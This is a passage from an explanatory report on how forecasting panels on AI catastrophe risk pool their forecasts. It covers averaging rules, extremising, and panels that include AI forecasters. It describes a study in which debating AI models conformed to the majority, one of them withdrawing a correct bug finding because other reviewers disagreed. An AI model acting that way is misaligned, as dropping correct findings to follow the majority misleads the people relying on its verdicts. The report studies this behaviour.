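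Participants disagreed about how a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy before 2070 would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as proof that people had learned to control it. Similarly, the LEAP figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because a world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition between countries or weaker regulation. An organiser who wants to know the effect of a policy should word the question so that members hold those other factors fixed.

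Conditional forecasts can also be unstable. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two escalating disasters, their median risk of catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, so the disasters went from raising their forecast of catastrophe to slightly lowering it. Important cruxes are therefore worth about an hour of participants' time rather than ten minutes.

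Forecasters also have trouble with very small probabilities. One sceptic in 2023 typed one in ten million but meant one in a million. Another raised his forecast tenfold more than once and admitted doing so "with frankly very little in the way of logic". But he had a good reason for the first increase. He saw about an even chance that he would change his forecast within seven years, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. By the averaging rule, his forecast at the time was therefore too low.

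Rounding can hide a crux. If an event should raise someone's forecast from 0.1% to 0.12%, a person who thinks in tenths of a percent will report no change, and the value of information will be zero. Organisers can instead ask, as in the trees, how many times more likely the catastrophe would become, and then show members the percentage their answer implies.

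## Combining the forecasts

Once the members have made their final forecasts, the organisers usually combine them into one number with a pooling rule. The choice of rule can affect a minority scenario more than anything the members said to one another. For the panel of ten, with eight members at 1% and two at 40%, common pooling rules give results from 1% to 8.8%, and a popular adjustment can push the result far below 1%.

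### Four ways to average

The mean, which is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, is 8.8% here. The median is the middle forecast in sorted order, or the point halfway between the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. It is 1%, and would still be 1% if the two dissenters had said 99%. For a trimmed mean, the organisers drop the same number of forecasts from each end and average the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves seven members at 1% and one at 40%, which gives 5.9%. Dropping two from each end removes both dissenters and gives 1%.

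To find the geometric mean of odds, the organisers first convert each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A forecast of 1% becomes 1/99 and a forecast of 40% becomes 2/3. They then multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back into a probability, which gives 2.3%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. On the logarithmic scale, moving from 1% to 2% is about as big a step as moving from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

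Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has an example with three outcomes, which could represent slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Expressed as odds, these forecasts are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome gives 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. Simple averaging would give 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%, so the geometric method puts more probability on the outcome both forecasters consider likely and less on the two where they differ most.

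The geometric mean of odds also gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain. One sceptic in the 2023 collaboration put the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If one of the eight members at 1% gave the same forecast, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.3% to under 0.5%, but the ordinary mean only from 8.8% to 8.7%. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric result zero, whatever the other nine members forecast.

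To compare the rules, suppose that events like this one happen with a true frequency q and that the panel reports f. With probability q the Brier score is (1 − f)², and otherwise it is f². The expected score is therefore

q × (1 − f)² + (1 − q) × f² = q × (1 − q) + (f − q)²

The q × (1 − q) part of the loss comes from chance, so no forecaster can avoid it. The extra loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the true frequency. The table gives this loss for two possible true frequencies (lower is better).

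| Pooling rule | Result | Extra loss if the true frequency is 1% | Extra loss if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 0.0002 | 0.0060 |
| Trimmed mean (one dropped from each end) | 5.9% | 0.0024 | 0.0017 |
| Mean | 8.8% | 0.0061 | 0.0001 |

The median is best if the true frequency is 1%, the geometric mean of odds if it is from about 1.6% to 4.1%, the trimmed mean if it is from 4.1% to 7.3%, and the mean if it is 10%. The organisers can't tell from the ten forecasts alone which case applies.

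The score they use also affects how bad each mistake looks. Under the Brier score, the penalty for reporting 1% when the truth is 10% is 1.3 times the penalty for reporting 8.8% when the truth is 1%. Under the log score from the previous section, the first penalty is 2.4 times the second, because that score severely penalizes giving a low probability to something that happens.

The mean, 8.8%, is the right estimate if a planner thinks that one of the ten members has the right probability but has no idea which. A planner may instead see the forecasts as ten pieces of evidence, most of which point to a low number. The right estimate then depends on where each member's evidence came from.

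### The diversity prediction theorem

People often say that disagreement makes a crowd wiser, and cite the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised in *The Difference* (2007). It is an equation about squared errors:

error of the mean forecast = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean

If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the average Brier score of the ten members is 0.0321, and their average squared distance from the mean forecast of 8.8% is 0.0243. The Brier score of the mean forecast is the difference between the two, 0.0077 after rounding. If the catastrophe happens, the mean forecast's Brier score is 0.8561 − 0.0243, or 0.8317 after rounding.

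So the mean can never score worse than the members do on average, but the median can. If the catastrophe happens, the median scores 0.9801, which is worse than the members' average.

Changing the forecasts changes both terms on the right, so the theorem doesn't show that a panel should seek more disagreement. Suppose the two dissenters had said 1% and no catastrophe followed. The panel would have had no diversity, yet the error of its mean would have been 0.0001 instead of 0.0077. Nor does the theorem show that the crowd beats most of its members. With the original forecasts and no catastrophe, eight of the ten score better than the mean. The equation is algebra, so it holds even for numbers chosen by rolling dice. The case for recruiting dissenters has to rest on evidence such as the pilot experiment, in which dissenters brought out facts that the others would have missed.

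### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two or more forecasters are each calibrated but don't always agree, any weighted average of their forecasts is uncalibrated.

Anna and Ben are both calibrated, and each says 67% for the light urn after drawing a light ball and 33% after drawing a dark one. When both say 67%, the average is also 67%. But two light balls make the light urn four times as likely as the dark one, so the right answer is 80%. When both say 33%, the right answer is 20%. The averaged forecasts are underconfident, meaning too close to 50%.

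To prove this in general, let p₁ and p₂ be the two forecasts, f their average, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Because Anna is calibrated, y averages 67% over the questions on which she says 67%, so over many questions the average of p₁ × y equals the average of p₁². The same is true of p₂. The average of f × y is therefore the average of (p₁² + p₂²)/2. If f were calibrated, this would equal the average of f². But f² is smaller than (p₁² + p₂²)/2 by (p₁ − p₂)²/4, so unless the two forecasts always agree, the outcomes vary more strongly with f than they would if f were calibrated.

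Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the mean through a cumulative beta distribution, a curve with two adjustable parameters that usually pushes the mean towards 0% or 100%. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, setting both parameters to 1 leaves the mean unchanged, and statisticians choose other values by fitting them to past outcomes. Setting both to 3 turns Anna and Ben's 67% into 79%, close to the correct 80%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It would also turn the panel's 8.8% into 0.6%.

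Jonathan Baron and colleagues give another reason for caution about averages in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near the ends of the scale mostly go towards the middle and pull the mean towards 50%. Someone who should say 2%, for example, might say 12% by mistake but can't say −8%. The errors don't have this effect on the median, or arguably on the mean of the log odds.

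Their remaining reason resembles the urn example. Forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence stay closer to 50% than someone who had all of it would. This pulls the median toward 50% too.

### How extremising can erase a minority scenario

Statisticians call the usual correction extremising. In a common version, they average the forecasts' log odds, multiply the result by a factor greater than 1 and convert it back into a probability. Ville Satopää and colleagues developed this method for geopolitical forecasts, and *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that their method significantly outperformed others in a large forecasting contest.

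Extremising the ten-member panel's combined forecast of 2.3% by a factor of 2 lowers it to 0.05%, or about one in 1,800. That is a twentieth of the lowest individual forecast, even though two of the ten members had forecast 40%.

A combined forecast can correctly fall outside the range of the individual forecasts, as Anna and Ben's 80% did. Whether it should depends on what the members knew, which can't be worked out from their forecasts alone. Suppose all ten began with a probability of 1%, the eight found no reason to change it, and the two dissenters each found separate evidence that took them to 40%. Each dissenter's evidence multiplies the odds by 66, so using both pieces gives a forecast of about 98%. If both dissenters relied on the same evidence, the right forecast is 40%. If all ten had instead started at 50% and reached the same forecasts through independent evidence, the evidence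 from the eight would bring the combined probability down to practically zero.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) measures extremeness from the base rate rather than from 50%. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one. The average needs correcting because every forecast already includes the base rate, and averaging them gives it too much weight. If the panel's shared starting point was 1%, extremising its mean forecast of 8.8% by this definition would raise it, whereas extremising away from 50% would lower it.

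Shared evidence weakens the case for extremising in either direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that it usually reduces the correction needed, and can mean that the pooled forecast should be less extreme than the average. They consider shared evidence common because experts often have similar training and use similar models. If the eight sceptics all read the same three papers, extremising treats those papers as eight separate bodies of evidence.

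*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää et al., 2014) also makes the right amount of extremising depend on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Extremising improves most averages, but teams of superforecasters who have shared what they know tend to agree already, and their average is probably close to the best available forecast. A panel that has followed the two-week schedule is in a similar position because its members have read one another's reasons. Extremising its final forecasts would correct for ignorance that the discussion has partly removed.

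The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that organisers are free to choose the factor and may choose badly, through error or wishful thinking. They can estimate it from questions that have already resolved. If they have none, nothing in the forecasts shows whether to use a factor of 1.5, which turns the panel's 2.3% into 0.4%, or a factor of 3, which turns it into about one in 80,000.

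### Weighting by performance

Another approach is to give more weight to members who have done well before. The best-known procedure is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Each expert answers a set of seed questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

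About one answer in ten will fall outside a calibrated expert's outer values. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. For example, a calibrated expert would have five or more answers out of ten fall outside those values only about once in 600 times, so an expert who does this badly gets a very low score. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. Calibration scores differ so widely that one or two experts often get most of the weight.

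Early comparisons made the method look better than it was because they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen held some questions back and found no clear advantage over equal weights. In a larger test in 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke set the weights with some of the seed questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. This is good evidence that the method can work when the seed questions resemble the real ones, though Cooke invented the method he was testing.

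The weight given to a minority scenario then depends on how well its supporters do on the seed questions. If the two dissenters earn half of the total weight, the panel's mean rises from 8.8% to 20.5%. If they fall below the cut-off, it drops to 1%. Organisers can write seed questions about next year's AI test scores, but in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views on the long-run risks. The weights might therefore mostly reflect who follows AI news and be a poor guide to who is right about catastrophe.

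Organisers can also use past performance to choose members instead of weighting their forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) found that small crowds of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger crowds of less accomplished ones, whether they traded in a prediction market or gave probabilities in teams. But finding the elite forecasters took thousands of participants and hundreds of questions. A small elite crowd can also lack anyone who believes in the minority scenario.

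The largest test of pooling methods so far, *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026), gives organisers little reason to look for a clever formula. Its 129 research teams submitted ways of combining forecasts by 1,182 people. The forecasts covered economics, politics, climate and sports over six months. Some algorithms significantly beat the mean and the median, most clearly in politics and climate, where the algorithms that did well tended to keep doing well. But almost nothing about an algorithm or its designers consistently explained its accuracy, and the teams were overconfident about their own entries.

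The main exception was that algorithms that used earlier outcomes, for instance to calculate forecasters' past errors, were more accurate in politics and climate. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 study with a similar result, in which researchers trained a statistical model on geopolitical events and used its output as weights, which improved on a simple average weighted by confidence. Earlier outcomes were the only input that reliably helped, and a panel on AGI has none of the relevant kind.

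### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method in *Nature* that needs no track record and can choose a minority's answer over the majority's. It has three steps:

1. Ask each person for an answer and for the percentage of other people who will give each answer.
2. Compare the share of votes each answer received with the average share that people predicted for it.
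3. Choose the answer that did better than predicted, which the inventors call "surprisingly popular".

Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose that 65 of 100 people say yes and predict that 75% of the others will agree. The other 35 say no, but they know the mistake is common and predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is then about 73% for yes and 27% for no. Since 35% actually said no, the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

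The method works because people who know the right answer can often predict the popular mistake, while people who make that mistake don't expect others to know better. Each person's prediction mixes the votes they would expect if Philadelphia were the capital with those they would expect if it weren't. An answer gets more votes if it is correct than if it is wrong, so a prediction that gives some weight to the correct answer being wrong will underestimate its share of the vote. In tests that included general knowledge, medical diagnosis and the prices of artworks, the method made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

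Applying the surprisingly popular method to a forecast requires a carefully chosen question. If the organisers ask whether a catastrophe is more likely than not, all ten panel members say no, including the two who put the chance at 40%, so the method can't detect the disagreement. If they ask instead whether the chance is above 10%, those two members, or 20% of the panel, say yes. Suppose the other eight predict that 5% of the panel will say yes and the two predict 10%. The average prediction is then 6%, and "above 10%" is surprisingly popular because the actual share is higher.

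That justifies looking hard at the dissenters' evidence, but not adopting their forecast. Nobody knows what AI will do by 2100 in the way that some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. The proof also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, which the participants in the 2022 and 2023 studies clearly did not. People who share a mistaken belief and know it is unpopular can produce the same pattern as people who know something. In a panel of ten, a single vote also changes the result by ten percentage points. The organisers have to ask before any discussion, because once everyone knows that two colleagues disagree, they will expect those two votes.

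Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a related method for numerical estimates in 2019. Each person gives an estimate and predicts the average of the others' estimates. The organisers then subtract the average prediction from the actual average and add the difference to the actual average. If the panel's mean is 8.8% and its members predicted 3% on average, the pooled forecast becomes 14.6%. The idea is that predictions about other people mostly reflect what everyone knows, so the difference shows whether members' private information supports a higher or lower estimate. titotal recommended that LEAP ask members about both their own beliefs and the panel's choice, which would collect similar information.

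### Ranges and dates

Each member may give a probability distribution instead of one number for a question such as when AGI will arrive. The organisers can average these distributions in two ways, which give very different results when the panel is divided.

Suppose that half the panel expects AGI around 2035 and the other half around 2075, and that each half is 80% sure of being right to within five years. To average probabilities, the organisers average the members' probabilities for each year. To average quantiles, they average the members' dates for each percentile, so medians of 2035 and 2075 become a median of 2055. The table assumes bell-shaped distributions.

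| | Early half | Late half | Averaged probabilities | Averaged quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2030 | 2070 | 2032 | 2050 |
| Median | 2035 | 2075 | 2055 | 2055 |
| 90th percentile | 2040 | 2080 | 2078 | 2060 |
| Chance of AGI by 2040 | 90% | almost 0% | 45% | under 0.01% |

Averaging probabilities keeps both peaks. Averaging quantiles removes the early scenario by merging the peaks into one at 2055, a date that every member considers almost impossible. An organiser who averages probabilities but publishes only the median will still report 2055.

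The two methods differ in which kinds of spread they keep. Within-forecaster uncertainty is the spread inside each member's own distribution, here a few years either way. Between-forecaster disagreement is the spread due to members' different views. Averaging probabilities gives a distribution whose variance is the sum of the two, with disagreement accounting for about 96% of it in this example. Averaging quantiles keeps the members' own uncertainty and discards the disagreement.

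Averaging quantiles can still be more accurate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), by Gneiting and Ranjan, cites Stephen Hora's 2004 proof that averaging the probabilities of two different calibrated distributions gives an uncalibrated one. The result is typically too wide, for much the same reason that Anna and Ben's average was too cautious. If ten economists use similar models and get slightly different dates for the next recession, averaging quantiles removes some noise and loses little. But if half the panel thinks AI will soon automate its own research and the other half thinks it can't, neither theory supports the compromise date of 2055. In that case, the organisers should average probabilities or leave the two distributions separate.

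### A million resolved forecasts

Prediction markets and forecasting websites also pool opinions, and many of their questions have resolved. In October 2026, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published a study of them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to its abstract, quoted in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), the study covers about a million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, which span twelve subject areas and run from hours to years. It found that, overall, events that the platforms gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

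The exact number of forecasts was 1,014,122, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language news report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. But the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections.

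The technology result matters most for a panel on AI because it is evidence against assuming that pooled forecasts always underrate dramatic change. It is still only weak evidence about AGI forecasts, since resolved contracts can't show how well anyone forecasts events decades away. Even if probabilities match frequencies overall, there could also be large relative errors at the bottom of the scale, where the difference between 1% and 2% is hard to see on a chart but doubles the risk.

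An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published abstract drops that sentence and puts more emphasis on the errors in "highly consequential areas", a more modest account that fits the evidence better. Forecasts can be calibrated and still leave room for improvement, since a forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated too, so Tabarrok was wrong to say of the calibration that you "can't beat that".

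In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) studied 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that calibration depended on the subject and on the time left until the outcome. On Kalshi, it also depended on the size of the trade. Most of the variation in calibration there followed these patterns, and the dominant one was persistent underconfidence. A correction that improves forecasts in one subject could therefore make them worse in another, so a panel on AI shouldn't borrow its extremising factor from election markets.

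### When to publish no single number

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to plan around. They think decision-makers most need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. A pooled figure can't show that, but it can be useful, for instance when a panel has to compare fifty questions. Organisers need a way to decide when pooling does more harm than good.

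The group should write down which pooling rules they would accept before they see any forecasts. Otherwise they can choose whichever rule gives the answer they like. When the forecasts are in, they apply all the accepted rules. If a record of similar resolved questions shows that one rule is better, they can publish that rule's result. Without such a record, they should not publish a single number if the accepted rules would lead the reader to different decisions.

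Suppose a ministry can spend $2 million on a precaution that would prevent a loss of $50 million. On average the precaution pays for itself if the chance of the loss is above 4%. The panel's median of 1% and geometric mean of odds of 2.3% are below that threshold, while its trimmed mean of 5.9% and mean of 8.8% are above it, so the ministry's decision would depend on which statistical convention it used to combine the forecasts. If the precaution cost only $200,000, the break-even point would be 0.4%. All four combined forecasts and every member's own forecast would be above that, so using a single number would do no harm.

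Organisers often don't know what decisions their readers face. In that case, they can withhold the single number whenever the highest acceptable result is more than three times the lowest. The threshold of three is a judgement, and a panel forecasting a very damaging event might use two instead. The panel of ten far exceeds both thresholds, because its mean is about nine times its median. Its organisers should report that eight members said 1% and two said 40%, and give each group's reasons. A reader who needs a figure for a model can run it with both figures and see whether the answer changes.

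## Panels that include AI forecasters

So far, every member of the panel of ten has been a person. An organiser could now add AI systems, which forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. They are cheap, so AI members could easily outnumber the human ones. If those systems all make the same mistakes, they could outvote the supporters of a minority scenario even though their votes represent little more than one independent opinion.

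### How good AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. On the questions from prediction platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

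Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected that the best systems may just be copying market prices. Its main evidence, in *Not So Fast*, is the institute's earlier finding that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying matters for a panel even if the scores are fair, because a copied forecast can be very accurate but only adds another vote for what most people already think.

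Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, in which bots can't see the forecasts of the people they compete against. Its score is zero if a team of the ten best bots does as well as a team of ten professional forecasters, and negative if the bots do worse. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, a gap that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). People still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

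These were questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Performance on them is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of AGI will be, for the same reason that a person's short-run record is.

AI forecasters are attractive mainly because they can do so much work. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He works with the company that built the system, but a year earlier he had argued that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He also points out that decision-makers need to explore many alternatives, and that convening people to forecast each one is often too slow and expensive. An AI system could produce conditional forecasts for fifty scenarios, including ones a human panel would skip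 because they seem unlikely.

### Many models, few voices

Averaging works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose that n forecasters have errors with the same variance v, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

If the errors were independent, m forecasters would have an average error with a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasters the group is worth:

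m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine leading models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected total of fewer than one if their errors had been independent. The comparable figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 votes across Kohli's three sets of sentences.

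The number of effective votes shows how much averaging can help, not how accurate the models are. A panel of nine copies of an excellent forecaster would have only one effective vote but would still forecast very well.

Forecasts show a pattern similar to the one Kohli found when models classified sentences. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models gave highly correlated forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The best combinations contained models that were accurate but unlike one another. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less correlated with the other models' forecasts.

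*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) defines diversity as weakly correlated errors and distinguishes it from spread, so an organiser can't judge it from how far apart the forecasts are. Three models might give a scenario probabilities of 2%, 5% and 9%, and all be too low because they learned from the same sceptical articles.

The developer's name is also an unreliable guide to whether models share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a test in which 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product information. The average correlation between two combinations' errors was 0.53 if their models came from the same family and 0.34 if they didn't. A new family therefore added more than a new prompt, though all 21 combinations together were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports no clear difference between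 families when 15 small models estimated numerical quantities. The correlation was about 0.65 by the measures least affected by extreme values, so the 15 models would be worth only 1.5 independent votes. Averaging many runs of the same model doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the random variation between runs but not the error they share.

The Metaculus results also favour a small team. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. The larger teams probably did worse mostly because they included weaker bots. But even among the best ten, nearly all the gain came from adding a second bot, as one would expect if the bots shared many of their errors.

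### What happens when models confer

AI forecasters can also read one another's answers and revise their own, as members of a Delphi panel do. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested how this affects disagreement. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, and Shu ran the code to check their verdicts. The models first judged each piece without seeing the others' verdicts. In each of three further rounds, they saw the other six models' verdicts with a short extract of the reasoning behind each, and judged again.

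After seven models debated their verdicts on pieces of code for one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but the majority's accuracy hardly changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 pieces of code. At least one model disagreed in 16 of those cases, so a careful reader would have had a warning. After the third round, the majority was wrong about 22 pieces, and all seven models agreed on the wrong verdict in every case.

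Shu tested whether the models had persuaded one another, or had at least followed the majority, by repeating the first round of debate with less information. The table covers the 280 pieces of code that had usable answers in every version.

| What the models saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts presented as other models' | 78.2% |
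| Nothing except a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

A second look alone produced about four fifths of the increase. Seeing the real verdicts took it to 91.5%, so the reasons added very little. But the models did follow the majority when they were shown one, and even when the verdicts were random, 89.5% of the changes went towards the majority verdict. One model correctly found a bug, then withdrew the finding because "the majority of reviewers" had called the code correct.

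Dalkey saw much the same in people who reconsidered their answers without feedback. The second-look result means that an organiser who asks an AI system "are you sure?" before saving its answer can erase a dissenting view, even if the system never sees another forecast.

The models were judging code rather than forecasting. They had to call each piece correct or incorrect, whereas a forecaster can move from 40% to 30% and still disagree with the majority. Shu also had to leave out more than half of the 600 pieces because at least one model gave an unreadable answer in some round, and these were disproportionately pieces on which the models had disagreed. The exact percentages therefore come from easier cases. The main result still held when Shu removed the model that gave most of the unreadable answers, and in a smaller test with mathematics problems.

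In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested AI forecasts on 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Groups of three models forecast separately, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others consisted of three copies of one of these models. The models in a group received either the same background information or different parts of it. The table gives the log loss of the median forecast for each type of group. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

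| Group | Background information | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

When different models shared their reasons, their forecasts improved by about 4%. Of the four tests, only this one gave a statistically significant result, and it would miss the stricter threshold that statisticians often use when they run several tests. Copies of the same model gained nothing from sharing reasons, perhaps because each copy received arguments it would have produced itself.

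Schneider and Schramm had expected discussion to help most in groups whose members held different information, as it does when a group solves a hidden profile by pooling its facts. But the background information did not improve the models' forecasts even before they conferred, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI groups are good at pooling facts. It also couldn't show what happened to an outlying forecast, because only the group's median was scored. An organiser can reasonably let different models exchange reasons, since this may improve accuracy slightly, provided the first forecasts have already been saved.

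### Agreement as a sign of an easy question

Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested whether seven AI forecasters deserve more trust when they independently give similar answers. The test used 928 forecasts of how the prices of shares, currencies and other assets would change over about three months. Each forecaster was a set of instructions for analysing an investment in a different way, and all seven ran on versions of Google's Gemini.

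Ramdowar compared the advisers' average forecast with a forecast that every price would stay the same. Overall, the advisers did no better. Their average was wrong by 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they agreed most, and by 21.1 points in the quarter where they agreed least. The no-change forecast was wrong by 9.9 and 21.2 points in the same two groups. So the advisers' forecasts were more accurate when they agreed mostly because the prices of those assets didn't move much.

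Ramdowar founded the company that runs the advisers, so he had little to gain from this result. The result covers one system over four overlapping periods, and a team of models from different developers might do better. But the comparison is easy to repeat. Before treating agreement among AI forecasters as a sign of reliability, an organiser should check on resolved questions whether the base rate was also more accurate when the forecasters agreed.

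An organiser can also check whether the forecasters agree too often. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often independent advisers should split. If 20 advisers each have a 90% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will be on each side 61% of the time. Seven advisers who are each right 80% of the time should all agree on about 21% of questions. If a panel agrees far more often than independent advisers would, its members may be making the same errors, though easy questions can also produce frequent agreement. In Kohli's main test, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

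### Using AI to widen the discussion

AI systems that narrow a panel's range of forecasts can still help widen its list of scenarios. An organiser can ask several models for futures missing from the list, or for ten ways rapid AI progress could happen by 2030. The suggestions will probably overlap. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended tasks. The organiser should therefore focus on ideas that only one model offered, and ask a human expert which of them make sense.

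The instructions can matter as much as the model. Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe one scenario in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't, which is a good way to make them consider both. It also advises them to put "extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for a question about next month, but on a question about rapid AI progress it would give every AI member the sceptics' starting assumption from the 2023 collaboration, and the resulting agreement would come partly from the organiser's instructions. It is better to run the question with and without that advice and record the difference.

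AI can also argue for a position that nobody on the panel holds or wants to defend in public. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give AI in decision-making, describes a system by Lee and colleagues in which members explain a minority view privately to an AI, which presents it to the group as its own. This protects a junior member who disagrees with a famous colleague. But it also hides that somebody on the panel believes the argument, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that it matters whether someone does. An organiser could have the AI present the view as that of an anonymous member, which would give the same protection without the deception. The review also cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate had little effect on how well groups used AI advice when it mainly challenged the majority.

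A more promising use is to help opponents agree on a test. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute between two groups of psychologists about why people overestimate the share of ethnic minority faces in a display. The question was whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two preregistered experiments. Participants did overestimate more in that case, and after seeing the results, the two groups moved closer together in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

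Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with a collaboration that had no AI help, so the experiments alone may explain the convergence. The participants could also run the decisive test at once, unlike the 2023 forecasters. For a panel on AI, a model is useful for preparation. It can turn an hour's interview into a list of claims and draft twenty questions with dates and resolution rules, which took staff a great deal of work in the conditional-tree study. Both sides should then correct the list, because a model may summarise the more familiar position better.

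### Adding AI members to the schedule

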